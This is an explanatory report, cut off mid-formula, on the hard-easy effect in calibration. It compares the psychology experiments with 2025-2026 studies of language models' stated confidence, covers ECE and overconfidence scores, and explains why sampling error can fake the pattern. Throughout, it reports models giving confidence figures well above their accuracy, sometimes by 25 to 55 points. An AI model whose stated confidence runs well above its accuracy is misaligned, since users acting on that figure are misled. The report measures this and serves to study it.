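# The hard-easy effect in language model calibration: real bias or statistical artifact?

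## What the hard-easy effect is and how confidence is scored

The hard-easy effect is a pattern in the errors people make when they judge how likely their own answers are to be right. They are overconfident on hard questions, less so on easier ones, and usually underconfident on very easy ones, meaning they are right more often than they expect. Psychologists described the pattern in the 1970s and have argued since the early 1990s about whether it shows a bias in judgment or results from how the experiments work. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report the same pattern in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

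A test about lifespans shows the effect clearly. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models had to guess the age at death and estimate the probability that their guess was within a given number of years of the true age. For a margin of one year either way, their average estimate was 34.2%, while the true probability, based on US life tables, was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, their average estimate was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

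| | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-year margin (hard) | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| Twenty-year margin (easy) | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

The models and the kind of question are the same in both rows, and the errors run in opposite directions.

### The scores

A judge, here, is any person or model that answers questions and says how sure it is. Its confidence is the probability it gives that its own answer is correct. Its accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. (The lifespan test is unusual in that the life tables supply the accuracy, as a probability. Most tests just count right answers.) The last column of the table is the overconfidence score:

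overconfidence score = mean confidence − accuracy

A negative score means underconfidence. Michael and colleagues borrowed this measure from psychology, where it is standard. Merkle bases a mathematical analysis of the effect on the same measure in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*.

The size of the effect can be measured by plotting each test's overconfidence score against its accuracy and fitting a straight line. The line's slope is called the hard-easy slope, and a negative slope is a hard-easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) used this line in their review of the human experiments, *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*. In the lifespan case, the score falls by 36.1 points while accuracy rises by 82.4, so the slope is about −0.44. If the slope were 0, the judge would be equally overconfident, or equally underconfident, at every level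 of difficulty. If it were −1, confidence would not respond to difficulty at all, so a ten-point rise in accuracy would lower the score by ten points. Some papers, including Michael and colleagues', regress on difficulty instead of accuracy, so their figures for the same effect are positive.

Calibration is a stricter standard than agreement between average confidence and average accuracy over a whole test, since averages can hide mismatches at particular confidence levels. It requires confidence to match accuracy at each level, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right, and likewise at 60% or 95%. In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of the early research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) explain how to draw a calibration curve. The researcher collects many answers with their confidence, groups them by confidence level (60% to 69%, for example), and plots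 the share of correct answers in each group against the group's mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

A calibration curve needs a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagined a judge who says 20% when she should say 35%, and 80% when she should say 70%. In their preliminary simulations, such a judge had up to a 50% chance of looking perfectly calibrated on a 100-question test.

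An overconfidence score of zero does not guarantee calibration. Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, gives the example of someone who is 60% confident on half the questions, 100% confident on the other half, and right 80% of the time on both. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the score is zero, although every single answer carries an error of 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE), a common summary in machine learning, catches this. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages:

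ECE = sum over bins of (n ÷ N) × |mean confidence − accuracy|

Here n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total number of answers. For Plous's judge, ECE is ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so a bin that is 15 points too high counts the same as one that is 15 points too low. Without the absolute values, the sum would be the overconfidence score. Suppose a judge gives 75% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right on a hard test and 90% right on an easy one. ECE is 15 points on both tests, but the overconfidence scores are +15 and −15. If the tests are equally long and their results are pooled, accuracy is 75%, so ECE and the overconfidence score are both zero and the judge appears perfectly calibrated. A hard-easy effect therefore shows up only in signed scores computed separately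 at each level of difficulty.

Lichtenstein and colleagues already listed a measure from 1961 that is nearly identical to ECE, and noted that none of the calibration measures they reviewed distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

### How people and models give their confidence

Most of the human experiments use questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In the usual format, the judge picks an answer and rates the chance that it is correct from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because a judge who thought the chosen answer less likely than that should have chosen the other. In the alternative format, the judge sees a single statement, such as "Absinthe is a precious stone", and rates the chance that it is true from 0% to 100%. Merkle calls these formats Choice-50 and No Choice-100, and older papers use the terms half-range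 and full-range tasks.

In the single-statement format, the judge rates how likely a statement is to be true instead of choosing an answer, so a researcher can score the ratings in two ways. One is to compare the mean rating with the share of statements that are true. The other is to fold the scale at 50%, so that a rating of 30% counts as answering "false" with 70% confidence. Suppose that half of 100 statements are true, and that a judge rates 50 of them 100%, rates the other 50 0%, and is right on 60 of the 100. The unfolded score is zero, because the mean rating and the share of true statements are both 50%. After folding, the same judge has 100% confidence and 60% accuracy, a score of +40. This report uses "confidence" to mean confidence in the judge's own answer, which only the folded version measures.

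With more than two answers, the lowest sensible confidence also falls below 50%. A judge who picks the likeliest of four options can reasonably give it as little as 25%. Results from two-answer tests, including the crossover point described below, must therefore be adjusted before they are applied to four-answer tests.

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in three ways. The most obvious is to ask the model for a number. Michael and colleagues asked their models for a probability between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for every option, rescaled the numbers if they did not add up to 1, and took the highest as the model's confidence. Models, like people, tend to give round numbers. On the lifespan test, 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem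 at length before they answer.

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of asking it to state a number. The model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 1. If A has 0.60, B 0.15, and C and D 0.025 each, the total is 0.80 and the model's confidence in A is 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75%.

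Token probabilities are a poor measure of confidence when the model reasons in writing first. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however shaky the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem but still compared token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The token probabilities tended to be higher and were often slightly worse calibrated. Some developers also don't make token probabilities available, and the team could not get usable ones for the DeepSeek models or OpenAI's o3.

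The remaining method measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. A researcher might ask the question twenty times, with the usual randomness in the model's output switched on. If fifteen runs give the same answer, confidence in that answer is 75%. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals or a stated probability, but strictly speaking it measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a confidence score of 100%.

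These methods can give different confidence scores for the same model on the same question, so a hard-easy slope depends on both the model and the method used.

### The finding of 1977

Studies going back to 1960 had found the most overconfidence on the hardest tasks. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff made the effect well known with the experiments in their 1977 paper, "Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?" In all of these experiments, participants chose between two answers.

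Two of the tasks were close to impossible. In one, people looked at twelve children's drawings and said whether each came from Europe or Asia. According to Plous's account, they were right 53% of the time and 68% confident, for an overconfidence score of +15. In the other, other people studied market reports on twelve stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time and 65% confident, for a score of +18. In a third task, people had to tell European handwriting from American. Those who first studied ten correctly labelled samples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than those who studied unlabelled samples, who got 51% right.

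Fifty psychology graduate students then answered general-knowledge questions, and the researchers split the results by how well the student did and how many students got the question right. The better students were substantially underconfident on the easy questions, and the weaker students were substantially overconfident on the hard ones. In the other two groups, confidence was close to accuracy. Weaker students on easy questions were 82% confident and 85% correct, and better students on hard questions were 71% confident and 69% correct.

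These groups were slices of a single mixed test, and the mixture might have shaped how people used the scale. To check, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave new people separate tests of 50 questions each, a hard one to 48 people and an easy one to 45. The calibration curves were essentially the same as before.

Lichtenstein and colleagues summarise all 16 of their two-answer experiments. Mean confidence ranged from 65% to 86% and accuracy from 43% to 92%, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two. People responded to difficulty quite reliably but not enough, since confidence covered a span of 21 points while accuracy covered 49. If those spans are a fair guide to the spread of the 16 results, confidence rose by about 0.91 × 21 ÷ 49 = 0.39 points for each point of accuracy, and the hard-easy slope was about −0.6.

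As tests get easier, overconfidence gives way to underconfidence. Juslin and colleagues put the crossover in the 1977 data at about 75% correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, quote their own earlier estimate as approximately 80%. The crossover also varies between groups of people. In the 1980 experiment, they estimated it at 78% for untrained people, 63% for people who had practised with feedback on their calibration, and 58% for professional researchers of overconfidence, who had apparently learned to lower their confidence.

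Overconfidence scores from tests of unequal difficulty are therefore a poor guide to who is the better judge. *The Psychology of Confidence*, a 1983 Perceptronics report to the US Office of Naval Research, gives an example. An earlier study had found people less overconfident about future events than about past ones, but the future events it used were also easier to judge. When Fischhoff and a colleague matched the two for difficulty, almost no difference remained. The same caution applies to ranking language models by their overconfidence on a single benchmark.

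### Three meanings of "real"

People who disagree about whether the hard-easy effect is real are often making different claims.

The weakest claim, that the pattern recurs in new data, has strong support in people. The 1980 experiment is a good example because it fixed difficulty in advance. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had noticed that sorting questions into hard and easy by the same answers being scored inflates the effect. So they had their secretaries pick 500 questions from almanacs, each comparing two numbers (does Las Vegas or Miami have more people?), and divided the larger number by the smaller. The 250 questions with the highest ratios, those above about 1.84, counted as easy and the rest as hard. Accuracy was 81.4% on the easy half and 57.8% on the hard half. The 12 untrained people were typically overconfident on the hard half, and 10 of them were underconfident on the easy half.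 Between the halves, their confidence shifted on average by only 37% as much as their accuracy did, compared with 60% for the experts.

Some researchers count the effect as real if it recurs. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation of the human effect is regression to the mean, in which extreme values of one quantity tend to go with less extreme values of another when the two are only loosely related. They still report a "powerful hard-easy effect" in language models as a finding. This is reasonable for some purposes, because someone deciding whether to act on a model's 90% confidence needs to know that the figure tends to be too high on hard questions, whatever the cause.

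A stronger claim is that noise and the choice of questions do not fully explain the pattern. The pattern's recurrence cannot establish this, because noise and a lopsided choice of questions recur too. Merkle argues that almost any judge, careful or careless, will show the effect in a realistic experiment, and that we therefore cannot infer from the effect alone how a judge arrives at its confidence.

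The strongest claim is that the judge misuses information it has. An effect can remain after every correction for noise and question choice without showing this. Suppose questions are drawn at random from two subjects, the populations of countries and their areas, and the judge's rules of thumb happen to work better for populations, but the judge has no way to tell. Its confidence will be about the same in both subjects, though its accuracy will be higher for populations. This mismatch between confidence and accuracy will recur however many questions one asks, yet the judge has made no mistake with the information available. Juslin and colleagues allow that a stable gap between confidence and accuracy is a "more genuine effect" than a measurement artifact, but they doubt that it amounts to a bias in how people process information.

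The main test in this report is whether the judge misuses information it has when it answers. The test depends on whether difficulty is visible, so that the judge can tell it from that information, or hidden, so that it shows only in the results. The margin in the lifespan test is visible because the question states it. Lichtenstein and colleagues give an example of a deceptive question, whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, whose difficulty is hidden from anyone who falls for it. A genuine effect is therefore an error in confidence that varies with visible difficulty and remains after accounting for sampling error, response noise (random variation between the probability a judge holds and the number it reports) and the selection of questions.

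Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were unsure how well people can perceive a question's difficulty. They suggested that, to most people, an easy question is just one they feel like giving a high probability. To correct for difficulty, someone who feels fairly sure would have to take a second, less natural step and lower the probability because the question looks hard. Both researchers were more sensitive to difficulty than the average expert in their experiment, but neither had consciously taken that step.

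## What studies of language models have reported

Most of the evidence for a hard-easy effect in language models comes from comparing results on existing tests. Besides the lifespan test, Michael and colleagues gave their eleven models five existing question sets. They report a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% over all their questions. (The results they list for each model average about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the gap is still nine points.) They call the hard-easy pattern in models a new finding, but Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had already reported one in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*.

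On four of the five sets, the models answered the questions themselves. These were logic puzzles from the LSAT (the American law school entrance exam), true-or-false trivia from a set called BoolQ, reading questions from the SAT college entrance exam, and school science questions from a set called SciQ. The averages over the eleven models are:

| Question set | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
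| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSAT logic | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| BoolQ | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| SAT reading | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| SciQ | 91% | 96% | −5 |

The models were slightly more confident on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, although they got far fewer of the puzzles right. A line through these four points has a slope of about −0.9, close to the −1 expected if confidence did not vary with difficulty.

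Michael and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but they describe this comparison of hard and easy tests as post hoc. The comparison is also weaker because the tests differ in much besides difficulty. BoolQ questions have two possible answers and models give one probability, while questions in the other three sets have four or five options and models give a probability for each.

No model scored near the LSAT average of 58.6%. Four of them (DeepSeek-R1, o3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right, and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. The mean overconfidence score was −2 for the four strong models and +41 for the seven weak ones. So the same puzzles were easy for some models and very hard for others, and all the overconfidence in the average comes from the weaker group.

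The LSAT result also rests on few questions. The researchers kept only the 86 of 230 that all eleven models had answered in a usable form. If unusable answers were more common on the longest puzzles, those 86 are not a fair sample. Across all the sets, the researchers also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", where one would expect low confidence. Still, each of the seven weak models was overconfident by 26 to 55 points, which is too much to be due to chance even with 86 questions.

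The fifth set, HaluEval, doesn't belong in a hard-easy comparison because the models didn't answer its questions. They rated the probability that ready-made answers, about half of them deliberately false, were correct. The "accuracy" of 52.12% is the share of true answers in the set, so it would be the same even for a model that spotted every false answer. The mean rating was 69%, so the models' ratings were too high on average, but that gap isn't evidence about difficulty.

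The prompt also presented the answers as the models' own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The wording of the HaluEval prompt may therefore explain part of the 17-point gap.

### Standard and hard tasks

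Results from somewhat newer models point the same way. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 38 tasks. The newest models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025. The paper mainly examines whether other self-ratings, such as effort, predict failure better than confidence does, but it also reports the gap between confidence and accuracy for each model on "standard" and "hard" tasks.

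The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection published in 2023. The hard ones came from benchmarks meant to test the most capable models, such as Humanity's Last Exam, competitive programming problems, and multiple-choice questions in languages like Wolof and Zulu. The researchers classified tasks as hard based on the benchmark's reputation for difficulty, not on the answers they were scoring, though that reputation usually comes from earlier models' wrong answers.

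The gap was larger on the hard tasks than on the easy ones for all twelve models, rising on average from +20 points to +42. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap rose from −2.5 to +19.6, and it was the only model with a negative gap on either set.

These gaps are not true overconfidence scores, because the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and the researchers stretched each model's ratings to run from 0 to 1. If a model never goes below 6, a 6 becomes 0 and an 8 becomes 0.5. This makes the size of any single gap partly arbitrary. The increase in the gap from standard to hard tasks is more trustworthy. If the same stretching applied to both sets, it exaggerated any drop in confidence on the hard tasks, which made the increase look smaller than it would on the original scale.

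The increase also depends on the rating used. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues treated a low effort rating as a sign of expected success, the average gap was about zero on the standard tasks and +13 on the hard ones. The models' effort ratings seem to have followed difficulty better than their confidence ratings did.

### Programming languages and the Dunning-Kruger effect

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) examines a closely related effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their own ability. Six models, including GPT-4o, Mistral and Phi-3, answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The study compared weak models with strong ones, and also compared each model's results across languages. Only the comparison across languages is a hard-easy comparison in the sense used here, because it keeps the model the same.

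Language models were reported to be more overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL and Prolog, where accuracy was low, than in Python and JavaScript, where they were well calibrated or even underconfident. Weaker models were also reported to be more overconfident.

Part of this evidence depends on an unusual measure called "relative confidence". The researchers asked models for their confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which they call absolute confidence. To measure relative confidence, they showed a model two questions at a time and asked which one it was surer about. They then used a rating method like the one for chess players to turn these choices into a strength for each question, and rescaled the strengths to run from 0 to 1.

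The result is a rescaled ranking, not a probability. Suppose one model gets 95% of its questions right and another gets 20%. If the rescaling is done separately for each model, each model's scores run from 0 to 1 and probably average somewhere near 0.5. Subtracting accuracy from those averages makes the strong model look about 45 points underconfident and the weak one about 30 points overconfident, whatever probabilities either model would assign to its answers. The researchers note that the strongest models look underconfident on relative confidence but not on absolute confidence, a pattern that rescaling alone could produce.

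The study's correlations don't support its claim either. A hard-easy effect would appear as a negative correlation between the overconfidence score and accuracy. The tables instead show the correlation between accuracy and absolute confidence minus relative confidence. The rank correlation is +0.775, so this difference tends to increase with accuracy. The researchers interpret this as greater overestimation by better models and in better-known languages, which contradicts their main finding.

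The tables also seem to contain a mistake. They list the same coefficients and the same p-value, about 0.00000002, for the 37 languages and for the six models, but an exact test of a rank correlation across six models cannot give a p-value below about 0.003. The remaining evidence is the plots of stated confidence against accuracy, which sort languages and models by the same answers used to calculate the overconfidence score.

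One analysis avoids that problem by comparing the models' confidence with three public rankings of how widely programmers use each programming language. Rarity is a good stand-in for difficulty because it is known before anyone answers a question and the model can usually identify which language a question is about. However, the table correlates the rankings with confidence, not with the overconfidence score, so it can't show whether confidence falls too little for rare languages.

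The researchers leave open whether the effect is cognitive or statistical. They list three possibilities: people and models share a cognitive mechanism, they have different mechanisms, or the effect is purely statistical, like regression to the mean.

### Are models worse calibrated on easy questions?

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, reports that large models "can paradoxically suffer increased miscalibration on easier queries". The actual comparison is narrower than this quotation suggests, which out of context could be mistaken for evidence of underconfidence on easy questions, or even of a reversed hard-easy effect.

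Chhikara tested nine models, mostly from 2024, on three sets of factual questions: SimpleQA (hard), FaVIQ (moderate) and TriviaQA (easy). Expected calibration error (ECE) was much lower on the easy set. GPT-4o had an accuracy of 35% and an ECE of 45 points on SimpleQA, compared with 90% and 7 points on TriviaQA. Chhikara also turned the questions into multiple choice by adding three plausible wrong answers. The "paradox" is that on TriviaQA this raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 95.55% but also raised its ECE slightly, from 7.1 to 8.3 points. GPT-4-turbo's ECE rose from 2.5 to 4.8 points, while ECE fell for the other seven models.

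Chhikara suggests that the options inflated the models' confidence, but overconfidence can't account for all of GPT-4o's calibration error. GPT-4o was right 95.55% of the time and confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add at most 4.45 points to its ECE. At least 3.85 points must therefore come from bins where it was underconfident. This means its overall overconfidence score was at most +0.6 and may well have been negative. By the same calculation, only 0.2 points of GPT-4-turbo's ECE must come from underconfidence, so almost all of it could be overconfidence.

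The same reasoning applies to hard questions. GPT-4o-mini answered about 8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and had an ECE of 75 points. Underconfidence can't contribute more to the ECE than the model's accuracy, about 8 points, so the overconfidence score must have been at least about +55.

Adding answer options also makes a question easier without changing its subject. On SimpleQA, the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 73% and cut its ECE from 45 points to 4. If nearly all of the original error was overconfidence, GPT-4o's mean confidence was about 80% without the options and between 70% and 77% with them, so it did not rise even though accuracy doubled. This is probably better evidence of a hard-easy effect than the claim about easier queries, although the options changed the questions' format as well as their difficulty.

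### Hard questions without overconfidence

Some very hard questions don't produce overconfidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 unpublished four-option questions. A quarter were about details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The rest covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, and exact words from well-known books.

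Overconfidence did not always grow with difficulty. The best-calibrated models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, which were the hardest. They gave a confidence of about 25%, the chance that a random guess is correct, but were right more often than that. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions, was slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

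There are a few reasons to be cautious about this result. The prompt stated that 25 means "guessing randomly among the 4 options", which gave the models the correct confidence for a pure guess. Some of the unknowable answers may also have been guessable, since some colours are likelier than others for a kiosk. And each category has only 50 questions, so a pure guesser's accuracy would vary by about six points between sets of that size. Running each model three times on the same questions doesn't fix this.

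The result still matters because these questions are unusual: a model can recognize from the question alone that it has no way of knowing the answer. When asked for the exact words of a book, it can mistake a wrong memory for a right one. The contrast suggests that models can lower their confidence when a question is obviously hard, at least when the prompt specifies how low to go.

Newer models give another exception. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models had to name the person who wrote a text, such as a story, a scientific paper or a Reddit comment. There were no four options to fall back on, and accuracy was low for every model. The results for models current in November 2026 were:

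| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% | −9.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% | +6.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 22.3% | 14.8% | +7.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% | +38 |

Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong nearly three times out of four and still underconfident, so a model can have low accuracy without being overconfident. The most accurate model in the table has the lowest score and the least accurate has the highest, but that is a difference between judges, as with the LSAT puzzles. To find a hard-easy effect in any one model, one would need to compare its results on texts whose authors are easier and harder to identify.

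### Other results from late 2026

The largest recent gap between confidence and accuracy comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and give its probability of success for each. After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's mean probability was 61.7%, but it settled nine of the 87, or 10.3%, which gives an overconfidence score of +51.

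Solving nine open problems is impressive, and the model's probabilities helped to rank the conjectures. A randomly chosen success had a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time. But the model selected only problems it rated highly, which makes overconfidence likely. Even if its errors were as often too low as too high overall, such a list would contain a disproportionate number that it had overrated. Nobody knows how much of the gap this explains, because there are no ratings for the problems it left out. The study also has no easy problems for comparison. Its probabilities are forecasts made before the work began, whereas the other studies measure confidence in an answer the model has already given or is giving.

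*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) is more useful for the hard-easy question because it deliberately varied difficulty by having models answer questions from either clean or buried evidence. Adding up the published confidence bands for Claude Fable 5 gives 91.8% confidence and 89.4% accuracy with clean evidence, and 88.2% confidence and 80.5% accuracy with buried evidence. Overconfidence therefore rose from about 2 to about 8 percentage points, a slope of −0.6 relative to accuracy. This matches the rough figure for the early human experiments, but it comes from only two points with about 120 answers each, so the true slope could be quite different.

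In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and 82% correct, and it put almost all its answers in the top confidence band. A model that does this will have a slope near −1, because its confidence can barely change with its accuracy.

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that this kind of rigidity is common. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six leading models tried to pick out a teenager's answer. Average confidence differed a lot between models, but for five of the six, confidence either gave no useful indication of which answers were right or tended to be higher on wrong answers. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* reports overconfidence scores of +18 for GPT-6 Luna and +16 for GPT-6 Sol when they judged whether texts contained false claims. Among what the paper calls decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in the score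 and the model only 15%. This pattern would be expected if each model's confidence stays near its usual level while its accuracy changes with the dataset. However, both studies used quite narrow tasks, and neither directly tested the hard-easy effect.

### How the studies defined difficulty

Whether these results can show a genuine effect depends largely on how the researchers defined difficulty. If they used the same answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, a few lucky answers would make a set of questions look easier and the model look underconfident. The table lists the definition of difficulty in each study that compares difficulty levels or could be read as doing so.

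| Study | Newest models tested | How difficulty was defined | Does the definition use the scored answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues, existing question sets | 2025 | Average accuracy on each set | Yes |
| *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, main analysis | 2024 | Accuracy in each language, or of each model | Yes |
| *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, rarity analysis | 2024 | Public rankings of how widely used each language is | No |
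| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Late 2025 | Choice of benchmark | No, but "hard" benchmarks are ones where models were expected to struggle |
| Chhikara | 2025 | Choice of question set, and presence or absence of answer options | No |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Early 2026 | Type of question, including unknowable ones | No |
| *Frontier models need only one text* | Late 2026 | No levels of difficulty; models differ in accuracy on the same task | Yes, if one ranks the models by accuracy |
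| Khaitan and colleagues | 2026 | No levels of difficulty; the model chose problems it rated at 50% or more | No, but the choice uses the model's own confidence |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | 2026 | Clean or buried evidence | No |

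## Sampling error that enters both sides of the comparison

When difficulty and overconfidence are both calculated from the same answers, accuracy is used to measure difficulty and is also subtracted from confidence to give the overconfidence score. Sampling error alone can therefore make a judge appear to have a hard-easy effect when it has none.

Juslin and colleagues call this "linear dependency" and illustrate it with four invented results. The judge is always 75% confident and would get 75% right over a very large number of such questions. On the questions it faces, chance moves its accuracy up or down by five points.

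| Test | Confidence | Long-run accuracy | Chance | Observed accuracy | Overconfidence score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | +5 | 80% | −5 |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | −5 | 70% | +5 |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | +5 | 80% | −5 |
| 4 | 75% | 75% | −5 | 70% | +5 |

The score falls by ten points as accuracy rises by ten, so the hard-easy slope and the correlation are both −1. Yet this judge has no bias, reports its confidence without noise, and takes four equally hard tests. The line crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at 75% correct, as in the 1977 data.

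The five points due to chance are sampling error in accuracy, the difference between accuracy on the questions asked and accuracy over many such questions. Juslin and colleagues expect this error to be large in general-knowledge tests. People answer many of these questions by inference, and any rule of inference works for some questions and fails for others. By chance, a short test can include unusually many questions on which the rule fails. Reducing this error requires more questions. Testing more people doesn't help much if they all rely on the same rule, and neither does running a language model again on the same questions.

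### When the slope is negative

Merkle worked out exactly when a set of results will show the effect. He treats it as a negative covariance, across tests, between accuracy and the overconfidence score. (Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. A quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, or sd.) The derivation takes three lines:

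covariance(accuracy, score) = covariance(accuracy, confidence − accuracy)

= covariance(accuracy, confidence) − variance(accuracy)

= sd(accuracy) × [sd(confidence) × correlation − sd(accuracy)]

The correlation here is the one between confidence and accuracy. Since a standard deviation can't be negative, the sign depends on the bracket, and there is a hard-easy effect exactly when

sd(confidence) × correlation < sd(accuracy)

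If confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does, overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) must correlate negatively with accuracy, because the correlation between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 1. The 16 early experiments by Lichtenstein and colleagues easily meet this condition, since accuracy ranged more than twice as widely as confidence.

Dividing the second line of the derivation by the variance of accuracy turns it into a statement about slopes:

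hard-easy slope = slope of confidence on accuracy − 1

A hard-easy effect means that confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy. Psychologists often call this insensitivity to difficulty and offer it as the explanation. Merkle objects that insensitivity, defined this way, is more of an effect than an explanation, because it is inferred from the same data that show the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues partly attribute the effect in language models to confidence being less responsive to difficulty than accuracy is, so their explanation has this problem too.

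Two kinds of judge satisfy the condition. One is careless, like Merkle's example of an undergraduate who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, and gives confidence ratings unrelated to the questions. Its correlation is zero, so its slope is −1. The other is perfect and reports the exact probability that each of its answers is right. On any given test, its accuracy equals its mean confidence plus luck, so its score equals the luck with the sign reversed. Good luck raises accuracy and lowers the score, and bad luck does the opposite. A judge that is calibrated on every question therefore shows a hard-easy effect across tests, which Merkle admits is unintuitive.

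For judges between these extremes, he uses a simple model. The judge has a well-calibrated probability, t, of being right on each question, and reports t plus a random error with variance σ². Every test draws its questions from the same pool. For tests of K questions, the variances are:

variance(accuracy) = [average of t(1 − t) + variance(t)] ÷ K

variance(confidence) = [variance(t) + σ²] ÷ K

(Merkle's versions also divide both by the number of tests, which makes no difference to the comparison.) The term t(1 − t) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for a question the judge has a 90% chance of getting right, and 0 for a certainty. The two lines differ only in this term and σ², so confidence varies less than accuracy whenever

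σ² < average of t(1 − t)

If t is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the average of t(1 − t) is 0.167. Merkle thinks a more realistic pool has many guesses and many certainties. If 30% of the questions are pure guesses, 30% are certainties and the rest lie in between, the average is 0.145. Estimates of σ² from human experiments run from about 0.015 to 0.03, far below either limit. To avoid the effect, a judge would have to be nearly certain about every question, which would make the test useless for studying confidence.

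Merkle also ran simulations that kept reported confidence between 0% and 100%. Each simulated data set had 1,000 tests of 50 questions. Of the 353,495 data sets, all but 146 showed a hard-easy effect, and the exceptions all came from pools at the extreme edge of the range he tried.

His limit on σ² is stricter than necessary. Random error unrelated to the questions increases the variance of confidence but does not, on average, change its covariance with accuracy. In his model without scale ends, the expected covariance is therefore negative however noisy the judge is.

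Since perfect and careless judges both show the effect, Merkle concludes that it "tells us nothing about the 'goodness' of a judge".

### The sign and the size

This conclusion is right about the sign of the slope, but not necessarily about its size. Merkle's model assumes that all tests come from one pool, so no test is really harder than another. He calls this a simplification that one could relax, and it matters a great deal here.

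In his model, the perfect judge's slope is

−(average of t(1 − t)) ÷ (average of t(1 − t) + variance(t))

With his realistic pool, where the variance of t is 0.0425, the slope is −0.145 ÷ 0.1875, or about −0.77. K cancels, so the slope is the same for tests of 10 questions and tests of 1,000. The results vary less on longer tests, however. The standard deviation of accuracy is about 14 points for 10-question tests and 1.4 points for 1,000-question tests. Long tests therefore differ so little in accuracy that nobody would call one with 74% correct hard and one with 76% easy.

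Researchers who look for a hard-easy effect usually compare tests that do differ, such as school science and logic puzzles. Suppose that the average true probability on a test varies from test to test with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a variance of 0.0225. A perfect judge's confidence follows these averages exactly. Its accuracy equals the average plus luck, and the luck has a variance of 0.145 ÷ K. The slope is then

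−(0.145 ÷ K) ÷ (0.0225 + 0.145 ÷ K)

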